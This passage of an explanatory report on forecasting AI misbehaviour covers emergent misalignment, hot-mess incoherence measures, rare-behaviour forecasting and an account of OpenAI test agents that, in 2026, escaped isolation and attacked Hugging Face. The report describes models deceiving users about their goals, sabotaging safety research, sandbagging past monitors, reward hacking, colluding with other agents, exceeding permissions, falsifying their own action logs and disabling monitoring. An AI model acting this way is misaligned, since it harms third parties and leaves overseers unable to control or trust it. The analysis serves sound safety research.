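3. Making the assistant more malicious in general is one way to do this, and it works for all 6,000 tasks at once.
4. The same character answers other questions too, so some of those answers also become malicious.

The model could instead have learned to be malicious only when writing code. A small calculation shows why it might become broadly malicious. Suppose the assistant could be one of three characters. A helpful one writes insecure code 1 time in 100, while a broadly malicious one and one that is malicious only when writing code both do so 80 times in 100. Suppose also that, before fine-tuning, the broadly malicious character has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The character that is malicious only when writing code hardly appears in human writing, so it gets a probability of 1 in 100,000.

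After three insecure answers, the calculated probability of the broadly malicious character is about 99 per cent. More examples of the same kind can't distinguish it from the narrow character, because both write the same code. The training data are ambiguous in the same way as the game levels where the coin was always at the end.

The calculation also implies that nearly every answer should be malicious, but most of GPT-4o's were not. Evans suggested that training stops pushing the model to change once it reliably writes insecure code, and that it still behaves like the old assistant by default on questions that don't look like the training tasks. This fits the finding that misaligned answers became more common when the researchers asked for answers in the form of code. But he offered this explanation after seeing the 20 per cent figure, and he admitted that nobody ultimately knows why the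 rates are what they are.

### Evidence from inside the models

In 2025, OpenAI's researchers looked for such a character inside the model. As a network processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break these down into simpler patterns, called features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic or style. They report that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which was then active on questions unrelated to code.

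The researchers could also make a model more or less misaligned by turning such features up or down, which shows that the features affect the answers and aren't just correlated with them. In their replies to the referees, Betley and colleagues list the five most influential features. One is the toxic persona, and the other four involve sarcasm or satire, such as jokingly bad advice. So the character may be more like someone playing a villain than a determined villain, which would also explain why many of the answers sound cartoonish.

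A rival explanation is that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training that developers give a model after pre-training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes the effect this way, and the sceptical referee suggested something similar. But Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pre-trained before the fine-tuning, so it had no safety training to lose. The test was imperfect because the model answered everything with code and the researchers had to present their questions as part of a programming task.

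### Learning to cheat in Anthropic's training

Few developers would deliberately train a model on thousands of hidden security flaws. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study with a more realistic starting point. Evans, who did not work on the study, described it to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic trained a Claude model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, much as it trains its products. Some tasks allowed reward hacking, and the model learned to do it.

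As it learned to cheat, the model also developed bad behaviours unrelated to coding. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful and harmless. When Anthropic had the model work on safety research in one of the company's own code repositories, it tried to sabotage the research. Evans had told AXRP a few months earlier that misaligned models might act much more nicely than they talked, but this one did not.

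OpenAI had found a milder effect than Anthropic did. According to Betley and colleagues' replies, fine-tuning on reward hacking made OpenAI's models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. The two companies used different models and training methods, and nobody could have predicted Anthropic's result from OpenAI's.

Evans also described an accidental case at Anthropic. AI companies keep internal versions of their models that answer every request, including dangerous ones, to measure what the models could do without safeguards. Anthropic wanted these versions only to be obedient, but some turned out to be somewhat malicious themselves, and staff had been using them without realising this.

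### Remedies that leave a trigger behind

Researchers have found several ways to reduce emergent misalignment. One is to mix good examples into the training data, although the amount needed varies. In OpenAI's experiments, insecure code caused misalignment only when it made up at least 75 per cent of the examples, while for bad medical advice 25 per cent was enough. Another is to train the model further on a small number of good examples, which may come from a different subject.

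A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable in this context. The model can then learn to write insecure code without its character changing. The method works for much the same reason that the comparison group, in which users asked for the flaws, did not misbehave elsewhere.

Models treated in these ways look almost fully aligned on ordinary questions. But Evans told 80,000 Hours that the misalignment often returns when the conversation resembles the original bad data. In one experiment, his group trained a model on recipes that were normal except for the fish and seafood ones, which contained a poisonous ingredient. When they asked the model how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when they asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships.

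A developer might test this model on thousands of ordinary questions and never mention the sea. In that case, the remedy would make harmful answers rarer but the model's behaviour harder to predict.

### Predicting the next surprise

If the idea of a general character is right, training on narrow kinds of harmful advice should have the same effect as training on insecure code. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London found that it did when they trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They found more misalignment than with insecure code.

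Evans's group also used the idea to design an experiment. They wrote 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, such as a love of Wagner, which together matched Adolf Hitler. A model trained on them gave its name as Hitler and expressed his political views, although none of the training examples mentioned politics. The researchers had adjusted the set-up to make this work, so the experiment shows that they could produce the effect on purpose but doesn't show that they could predict when it would happen by accident.

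The strength of the effect is harder to predict. The table shows the share of misaligned answers that Betley and colleagues reported to the referees for two models trained on harmful advice in three fields.

| Harmful advice about | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 18% | 48% |
| Law | 5% | 40% |
| Security | 14% | 51% |

Suppose a forecaster knew every figure except the effect of legal advice on GPT-4.1. In Qwen, legal advice had a little over a quarter of the effect of medical advice. Applying the same ratio to GPT-4.1 gives about 13 per cent, but the actual figure was 40 per cent.

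Some people, including Yudkowsky, took emergent misalignment as good news. If a little training on bad behaviour makes a model generally bad, a little training on good behaviour might make it generally good. Evans was wary of this argument because models often generalise in unexpected ways. He also worried that a model might learn to be malicious only in subtle ways, which would be harder to notice than praise for Nazis.

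His own group was surprised again when it trained a model to name birds using harmless nineteenth-century names that have since fallen out of use. The model often behaved as if it were living in that century. When asked about a recent invention, it might mention the electric telegraph, and it sometimes expressed the period's views about women. The researchers had not been looking for this, although by then they probably knew as much about such effects as anyone. It happens with some language models and not others, and they are still trying to find out why.

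They can explain the bird result with the same idea, since a character who uses old names for birds probably lives in an earlier time. But a set of training examples can fit many characters, and nobody can use the explanation to predict which one a particular model will adopt, or whether the model will change at all.

The explanation helps even less with another of the group's findings. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any that might be associated with owls. A second model trained on the rest also came to prefer owls. This worked much better when both models came from the same original model, so the numbers probably didn't carry a hidden meaning that any reader could find. Evans can roughly explain how this happens, but not why a preference for owls should affect a model's choice of numbers.

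Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors offers a way to measure a model's character. Researchers compare a model's activations on examples with and without a trait, such as malice, and use the difference as a vector representing that trait. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting this vector changes how misaligned a model is, during training and afterwards. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for 80,000 Hours, notes that this lets people influence the behaviour but does not fully explain what a model represents by an idea like evil.

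Developers could also use such a vector for forecasting, by checking before training whether the answers in their data lie unusually far in the direction of malice. This would be most useful for traits that somebody has already thought to measure. A developer who checked the list of birds for malice might well find none, and would have had little reason to check it for signs of the nineteenth century.

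## Whether models fail by pursuing a wrong goal or at random

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about a fifth of the selected questions and ordinary answers to the rest. If someone asked it twice about an unhappy marriage, it might suggest hiring a hitman the first time and seeing a counsellor the second. Such a model might have a malicious aim that shows only some of the time, or it might have no steady aim.

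A model that fails in a consistent way is easier to predict than one that fails at random. Suppose a bank uses an AI system that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of loan applications. If it always rejects people who have recently moved house, the bank can find the pattern and predict who will be rejected next. If the mistakes are random, the bank can predict only their rate, but an applicant who is wrongly rejected will almost certainly get the right answer by applying again.

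### The hot mess theory

Many arguments about superintelligence assume that it would pursue a steady goal, like the machine that maximises average happiness. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher now at Anthropic, questioned this assumption in a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that their behaviour is harder to explain as the pursuit of one consistent goal. Humans, for example, seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they constantly sabotage their own plans. He also thought that language models that behaved oddly were almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own, and that small changes in wording could change what they did.

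He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five people then ranked the whole list by intelligence and six ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

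Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He also noted that people may call behaviour incoherent because they don't understand it. A crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone, but people can explain less of what it does. This seriously complicates any judgement about superintelligence. AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, looked like a mistake to people who couldn't follow the plan behind it.

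A less coherent agent could also be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent coherently has an effective capability of 30.

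He did see one advantage in incoherence, because people would notice it at every stage of development, whereas an agent with a steady wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on them. It is plausible that people would notice frequent failures, but they can easily miss rare ones.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about coherence with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein was a member of the team. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

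Error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and approaches 1 if nearly all its error comes from scatter.

Suppose two models answer ten questions many times, and each is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The consistent model always gets the same six questions right and gives the same wrong answers to the other four. The erratic model gets each question right in 60 per cent of its attempts, so its average score on every question is 0.6. That is 0.4 short of perfect, which makes its squared bias 0.16. The remaining 0.24 of its 0.4 average error is variance.

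| | Consistent model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40% | 40% |
| Bias² | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.24 |
| Total error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.6 |

When answers are simply right or wrong, error-incoherence is the chance that, after a failure, another attempt at the same question would succeed. If the model trained on insecure code misbehaved equally often on all eight selected questions, its error-incoherence would be about 0.8, because an acceptable answer would follow a bad one about four times out of five.

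The team used this right-or-wrong version for coding tasks, where software either passes a test or fails it. For multiple-choice questions, they mostly asked the models how probable each answer was and used a measure that also depends on how the probability is spread over the wrong answers.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), the MMLU exam, software faults from SWE-bench Verified, and safety questions, such as how a model would react to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 samples per question. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

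Their most robust finding was that errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, dividing them into those longer and those shorter than the median. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer attempts were much more scattered.

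Developers can also limit how much a model reasons. Raising this limit slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of the models, perhaps because it gave them more opportunity to notice and correct mistakes. The reduction was much smaller than the difference in error-incoherence between a model's naturally long and short attempts.

The effect of model size on the consistency of mistakes depended on question difficulty. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long a reference model had reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. Larger models made fewer mistakes overall, and their remaining mistakes on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance as models grew, so the remaining mistakes tended to be less consistent, though this trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern on the hardest MMLU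 questions, but Llama 3 did not.

The team also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their ability to head for the right point improved faster than their reliability in reaching it. This is evidence that a network can learn the right objective before it learns to pursue it steadily, but the largest network had only about 5 million weights.

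Averaging several attempts reduces variance. When the researchers did this with o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers they averaged, and bias stayed the same. For the erratic model in the table, averaging four attempts would cut the variance from 0.24 to 0.06 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to about 0.27. But this method doesn't work for irreversible actions, such as deleting a customer's files, because the first attempt can't be undone.

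### Industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and lets the plant melt down. They still expect problems from training AIs to pursue badly chosen goals, so they want researchers to focus relatively more on reward hacking.

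That exception may cover a large share of real failures. The researchers believed that their tasks contained no meaningful mistakes in the objective, so the experiments could show little about what happens when the objective is faulty. On one of METR's research problems, the early version of o3 cheated on every attempt, so a measure of its failure to do the work honestly would show only bias and no variance.

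They attribute incoherence to the way a language model generates text or actions one step at a time, which lets small deviations add up unless something corrects them. They also say that only a vanishingly small fraction of systems that change step by step steadily optimise one thing, so developers shouldn't expect to get such a system without considerable effort.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM answers that systems able to write grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, and training produces them anyway. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and replied that this was his point, because developers have to work for every useful property. RobertM also noted that AI companies *are* working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein objected that companies try to reduce their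 systems' errors of any kind, but put no meaningful pressure on whether the remaining errors are consistent.

He is right that these are separate quantities. But then the rarity argument doesn't help predict the mix of errors, since a system with the right goal is rare in the same sense as a system that pursues any goal steadily.

### What the measure can miss

RobertM also objected that error-incoherence has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfect, yet nearly all of its error would count as incoherent. A broken program that always gives the same answer would count as extremely coherent. Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken program, but replied that the nearly perfect model would still be much better to have, because any goal it pursued that it wasn't trained to pursue would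 vary across copies of the model and over time.

This reply wrongly assumes that varied results always come from varied goals. A good poker player will sometimes bluff and sometimes fold with the same cards, and wants to win in both cases. Bias doesn't always come from a wrong goal either. A model that has learned an incorrect formula will give the same wrong answer every time without pursuing anything. RobertM argued that bias in the experiments with small networks reflected what the networks couldn't do and wasn't evidence of misalignment.

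They also disagreed about systems that hide their aims. RobertM complained that the study basically assumes this possibility away. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive system fits the definition of bias cleanly, since it consistently causes an outcome people don't want. That would be true if researchers could observe the outcome. But a system that behaved well whenever it thought someone was testing it would have low measured bias, and its few innocent mistakes might look erratic.

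Another critic on LessWrong doubted that the researchers had fully controlled for the difficulty of the questions. For many multiple-choice questions, a short argument may make only one or two options look plausible, while a longer one could support any of them. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of how the questions are built, even if reasoning for longer doesn't make a model more erratic. Comparing long and short attempts can't rule this out. The correlation can still be used to forecast mistakes on similar questions, but there would be less reason to expect it on a different kind of task.

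*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, also on LessWrong, argues that a single score hides differences that matter for fixing the problem. For example, an agent that deletes a database its user needed may have read a warning at the start and lost track of it after hours of work. It may never have seen the warning because it didn't look for one, or it may have taken the warning into account and gone ahead anyway.

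The post proposes tests to tell these apart. Researchers could repeat the warning just before the decision, and if the agent then stops, it had lost track of the warning. They could also give the agent an easy way to ask for more information. Failures that continue despite both changes would suggest that the agent's values are at fault. The post predicts that most failures come from losing track, which would explain why long tasks go worse, but it reports no results. If it is right, many of these failures would be more predictable than the word "random" suggests, because the danger would grow with the distance between a warning and the decision it concerns.

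### How much the results say about superintelligence

According to the paper's abstract, larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM thought this emphasis was selective, because coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. For Gemma 3, for example, error-incoherence on MMLU fell in four of the five question groups as the models grew. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherent errors, and that the third gave a mixed result. But the robust links came from the small networks and the 2023 survey, while the mixed result came from actual language models. RobertM's reading is therefore the better guide to what happens when developers make a language model larger.

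The team conceded part of the criticism. In a comment under RobertM's post, one member wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The member also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the paper's accompanying blog post, which he said the team had written hastily, and they revised it. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference website uses "incoherence", while another version of the paper uses "error-incoherence".

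Sohl-Dickstein still expects trends measured in toy systems to predict the errors of a superintelligence better than thought experiments can, because such trends have often held all the way up to capable models. The 2025 benchmark forecasts give this some support, since people who extended existing trends did fairly well. But extrapolation needs a consistent trend, and the study found one for the length of reasoning and none for the size of language models. His forecast therefore depends mostly on more capable systems taking on longer tasks.

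On LessWrong, a defender of the study explained how it could still bear on superintelligence. Many people fear that AI systems will become highly skilled while their goals remain wrong. Such a system should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did, because it would be skilled enough to achieve its wrong goal. If very capable models mostly failed erratically instead, that would be evidence against this fear. But the defender considered the existing results extremely weak evidence on the question.

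### Later evidence on consistency

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication on the stronger models of 2026. Related studies give conflicting answers, partly because they measure different kinds of consistency. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) examined models made misaligned through narrow fine-tuning, much like the ones trained on insecure code. It found that these models contradict themselves when asked the same question again. This makes it less likely that such training simply gives a model a malicious persona with settled views.

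According to the same study, it is disputed whether coherence rises or falls with capability. The study describes earlier work in which models made thousands of choices between pairs of options, and a single scale of preferences fitted the choices of larger models better. Yet models at every level of capability often failed a simple check. A model that prefers a week in Rome to a new bicycle should also prefer a week in Rome with free flights to the bicycle.

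*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reviews evidence that larger models have more consistent preferences and that reasoning reduces incoherence. It adds that people increasingly train for consistency directly, for example by teaching models to respond the same way to prompts that differ only in an irrelevant detail. If this works, it could change the trend that Hägele and colleagues measured, and a forecast based on 2025 models would not reflect the change.

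*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026) found that a model that reasons before answering is more likely to repeat the same wrong answer, which seems to conflict with their result. Both findings could be true, because the newer one compares reasoning with no reasoning, while theirs compares longer with shorter reasoning. But the newer result suggests that asking a model several times and accepting the most common answer can fail to catch errors, because the attempts may share the same mistake.

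## Tests before release and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Before releasing a model, developers give it thousands of prompts and tasks and use the results to predict how it will behave for millions of people. They can only estimate how often erratic failures will happen, and the worst failures may be too rare to appear in any test.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 independent test runs. If its true rate of misbehaviour were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those runs would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and a higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no more than about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the 95 per cent upper limit after n clean runs is 3/n.

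If people then use the model 10 million times, it could misbehave anywhere from zero to 10,000 times without contradicting the tests. To lower the upper limit to ten cases in 10 million uses, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs and a reliable way to check them all.

This calculation discards some information because it counts every run as either good or bad. A model that refuses a dangerous request may have had a 1 in 50 chance of agreeing, or a 1 in a billion chance, and a single refusal looks the same in both cases.

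### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use this extra information to predict failures that no test has yet produced. Their method has four steps.

1. For each test prompt, estimate the probability p that it produces the bad behaviour, for example by sending it hundreds of times.
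2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, such as the highest flood in a century. It means that as people try more prompts, the most dangerous one they find gets worse at a steady rate. Suppose that about one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1 per cent (10⁻³) chance of producing dangerous instructions, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 per cent (10⁻²) chance. Trying ten times as many prompts then multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −3 to −2. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase does the same.

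| Number of prompts | Exponent | Chance that the most dangerous prompt works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.89 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.59 | 26% |

A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably have seen no failure at all.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from a small sample of the prompts and checked them against a much larger sample. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 per cent were. Their method underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler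 method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ten.

The gap was wider for predictions of how common very dangerous prompts would be. Jones and colleagues were typically off by a factor of six or seven, and the simpler method by a factor of thousands. A sixfold error is large for someone deciding whether to release a product, but a prediction with that error is still far better than a clean test result alone.

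Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key word. In that experiment, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time.

They also tried to forecast misconduct by the model itself. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as one telling the model to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, with an average error of 5 percentage points for the worst instructions. But a model that picks the harmless option in a quiz might act differently when it has real tools.

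### When tests do not resemble use

All of these forecasts assume that the test prompts are a fair sample of what people will send later. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but didn't study what happens when it fails. Hostile users change their prompts after seeing what the model refuses, and customers find uses that nobody tested. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, because checking a forecast about billions of prompts would have cost too much.

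Tests and use may also differ because of evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises when it is being tested and may behave well only then. As models get better at recognising tests, even a large set of clean results becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a model always behaves well in tests it recognises. If it recognises all of them, clean runs provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. If it recognises nine out of ten, only 300 of the 3,000 clean runs provide such evidence, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and 10 million uses could include 100,000 failures.

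Researchers can count how often a model writes in its chain of thought that it might be in a test, but a model can recognise a test without writing this down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. A lower count for a newer model might therefore mean that it recognises fewer tests, or only that it mentions them less often.

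OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without its monitors noticing. Staff pushed the model to evade the monitors in these experiments, so the results are evidence that it can do this, but not that it tends to. Still, a developer who relies on tests would want the model to lack the ability.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents knew they were in a test, reasoned at length about how to pass it, and behaved much worse. This was the opposite of what people usually worry about, which is that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

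### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran several of its models on ExploitGym, a difficult set of tasks that measures how well AI agents can exploit flaws in software, to find out what the models could do and what safeguards they would need. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products and ran in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated this environment and expected it to keep the models isolated.

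OpenAI's agents still found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They took a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents responsible ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had never intended to release, though some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its agents on 20 July and disclosed its part the next day.

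Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. The counts are probably close but not exact. Some activity was missing from the data, and there was so much data that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

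OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most a few per cent attacked Hugging Face. But those agents influenced one another, whereas calculations about rare behaviour treat each agent's misbehaviour as independent. One agent set up the main message board to ask for help, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours.

Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board, and 5 per cent of agents will join one if it exists. A developer who tests 3,000 agents separately will probably see nothing. If the developer then launches 20,000 at once, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one will start a board, which about 1,000 others would then join. A developer who multiplied the rate for a single agent by 20,000 would have predicted only two cases of misconduct.

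Agents also changed one another's behaviour. One stopped because it recognised that harming real systems was unauthorised, then resumed after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to take part. Observing how an agent behaved alone would not have been enough to predict how it would act among other agents.

### Why the agents did it

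The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) on 29 July, was that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass the test. In August, METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The agents could already produce the answers the scorer required, but they had read about the test online and believed the scorer would also check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. On many tasks, the intended way didn't exist, so they looked for a general method of fooling the scorer, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face. They also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in small parts of about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated.

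OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include this check, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier and passed. As OpenAI points out, the attack didn't improve their scores.

Both explanations describe reward hacking, but they lead to different predictions. If the agents had wanted answers, keeping the answers off the internet might have prevented the attack. On METR's account, it would have made little difference. To predict that the agents would keep going after they had what they needed, a forecaster would have had to know about their mistaken belief as well as their desire to pass. The medical AI's observers had the same difficulty, since they knew its goal but not what it expected each treatment to do.

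Other parts of the behaviour were easier to anticipate. Researchers already knew that models cheat more when honest work is hard, and that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before July. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. From these facts, someone could have predicted a lot of cheating, though probably not that agents with different tasks would cheat together. OpenAI thinks this cooperation carried over from training that taught models to cooperate through approved channels.

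The test's conditions also affected the results. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100. A test without them therefore greatly exaggerates how often a ChatGPT user would see this behaviour. But a test with them would have underestimated the danger inside OpenAI, where staff were testing the model without those protections when it caused the harm.

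### Warning signs and the argument about foresight

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before the attack. An agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and late that month an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity took down one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team blocked the routes it knew about, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. The leaders handling the problem did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

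OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first understood the attack as a security issue and only later as the result of misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. Someone who treats it as a security issue may think the problem is over once the flaw is closed, but someone who thinks the agents are searching for any way to pass will expect them to look for another flaw, which they had found by 8 July.

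OpenAI could also have noticed a trend during a training run that contributed to the experimental model. Staff later found in the records that agents had probed their surroundings and communicated without permission more and more often as the run went on, but nobody had counted these incidents at the time. OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company had by then studied what to look for.

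California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He called the attack the predictable result of a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and writes in the next paragraph that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably".

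The two claims are compatible, because people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing its details. By early July, OpenAI had enough evidence to expect that its agents might get out again. It is much less likely that anyone could have foreseen hundreds of agents organising an attack on Hugging Face in particular because they had misunderstood a scorer. One of the independent investigators, who knows the field well, titled a piece in Planned Obsolescence *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Nobody seems to have collected experts' predictions beforehand, as Evans's group did for emergent misalignment, so people can easily overstate how much they would have expected.

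No court has tested Bonta's allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). If that is right, the attack was an extreme case of a fairly familiar problem. But we can't calculate how often it occurred without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what it counted as losing control.

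OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, with mixed results. On 20 September, an agent in training that was meant to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitors alerted staff after 15 minutes, who stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Associated Press notes that Bonta cites this in his complaint.

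### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI held back

OpenAI tried to make its tests of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, more like real work. It simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI also reports that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better.

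Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. This finding and OpenAI's could both be correct despite seeming to conflict, because most ordinary coding tasks offer little opportunity for such an attack. A model could behave better on those tasks and still be more dangerous when an opportunity arises. A company that wants help with its website would learn more from OpenAI's simulation, and one that plans to let the model probe networks would learn more from the institute's.

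Test results led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It announced the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking with the user, and that in some tests it did not accurately report its own actions. OpenAI described it as more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

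The new version had improved in one respect, by becoming less inclined to get "lazy" when a task was difficult. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also rarely given up, even on impossible tasks. If a new model is more persistent, forecasters therefore have a reason to test whether it is also more likely to exceed the limits set for it.

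This episode is better evidence for testing than a clean result would have been. If a model exceeds its permission in 30 of 1,000 realistic tasks, the developer knows that the behaviour exists and can estimate its rate on similar tasks at roughly 2 to 4 per cent. The developer can decide what to do without an exact forecast, because any rate in that range may be too high for an agent with access to people's files.

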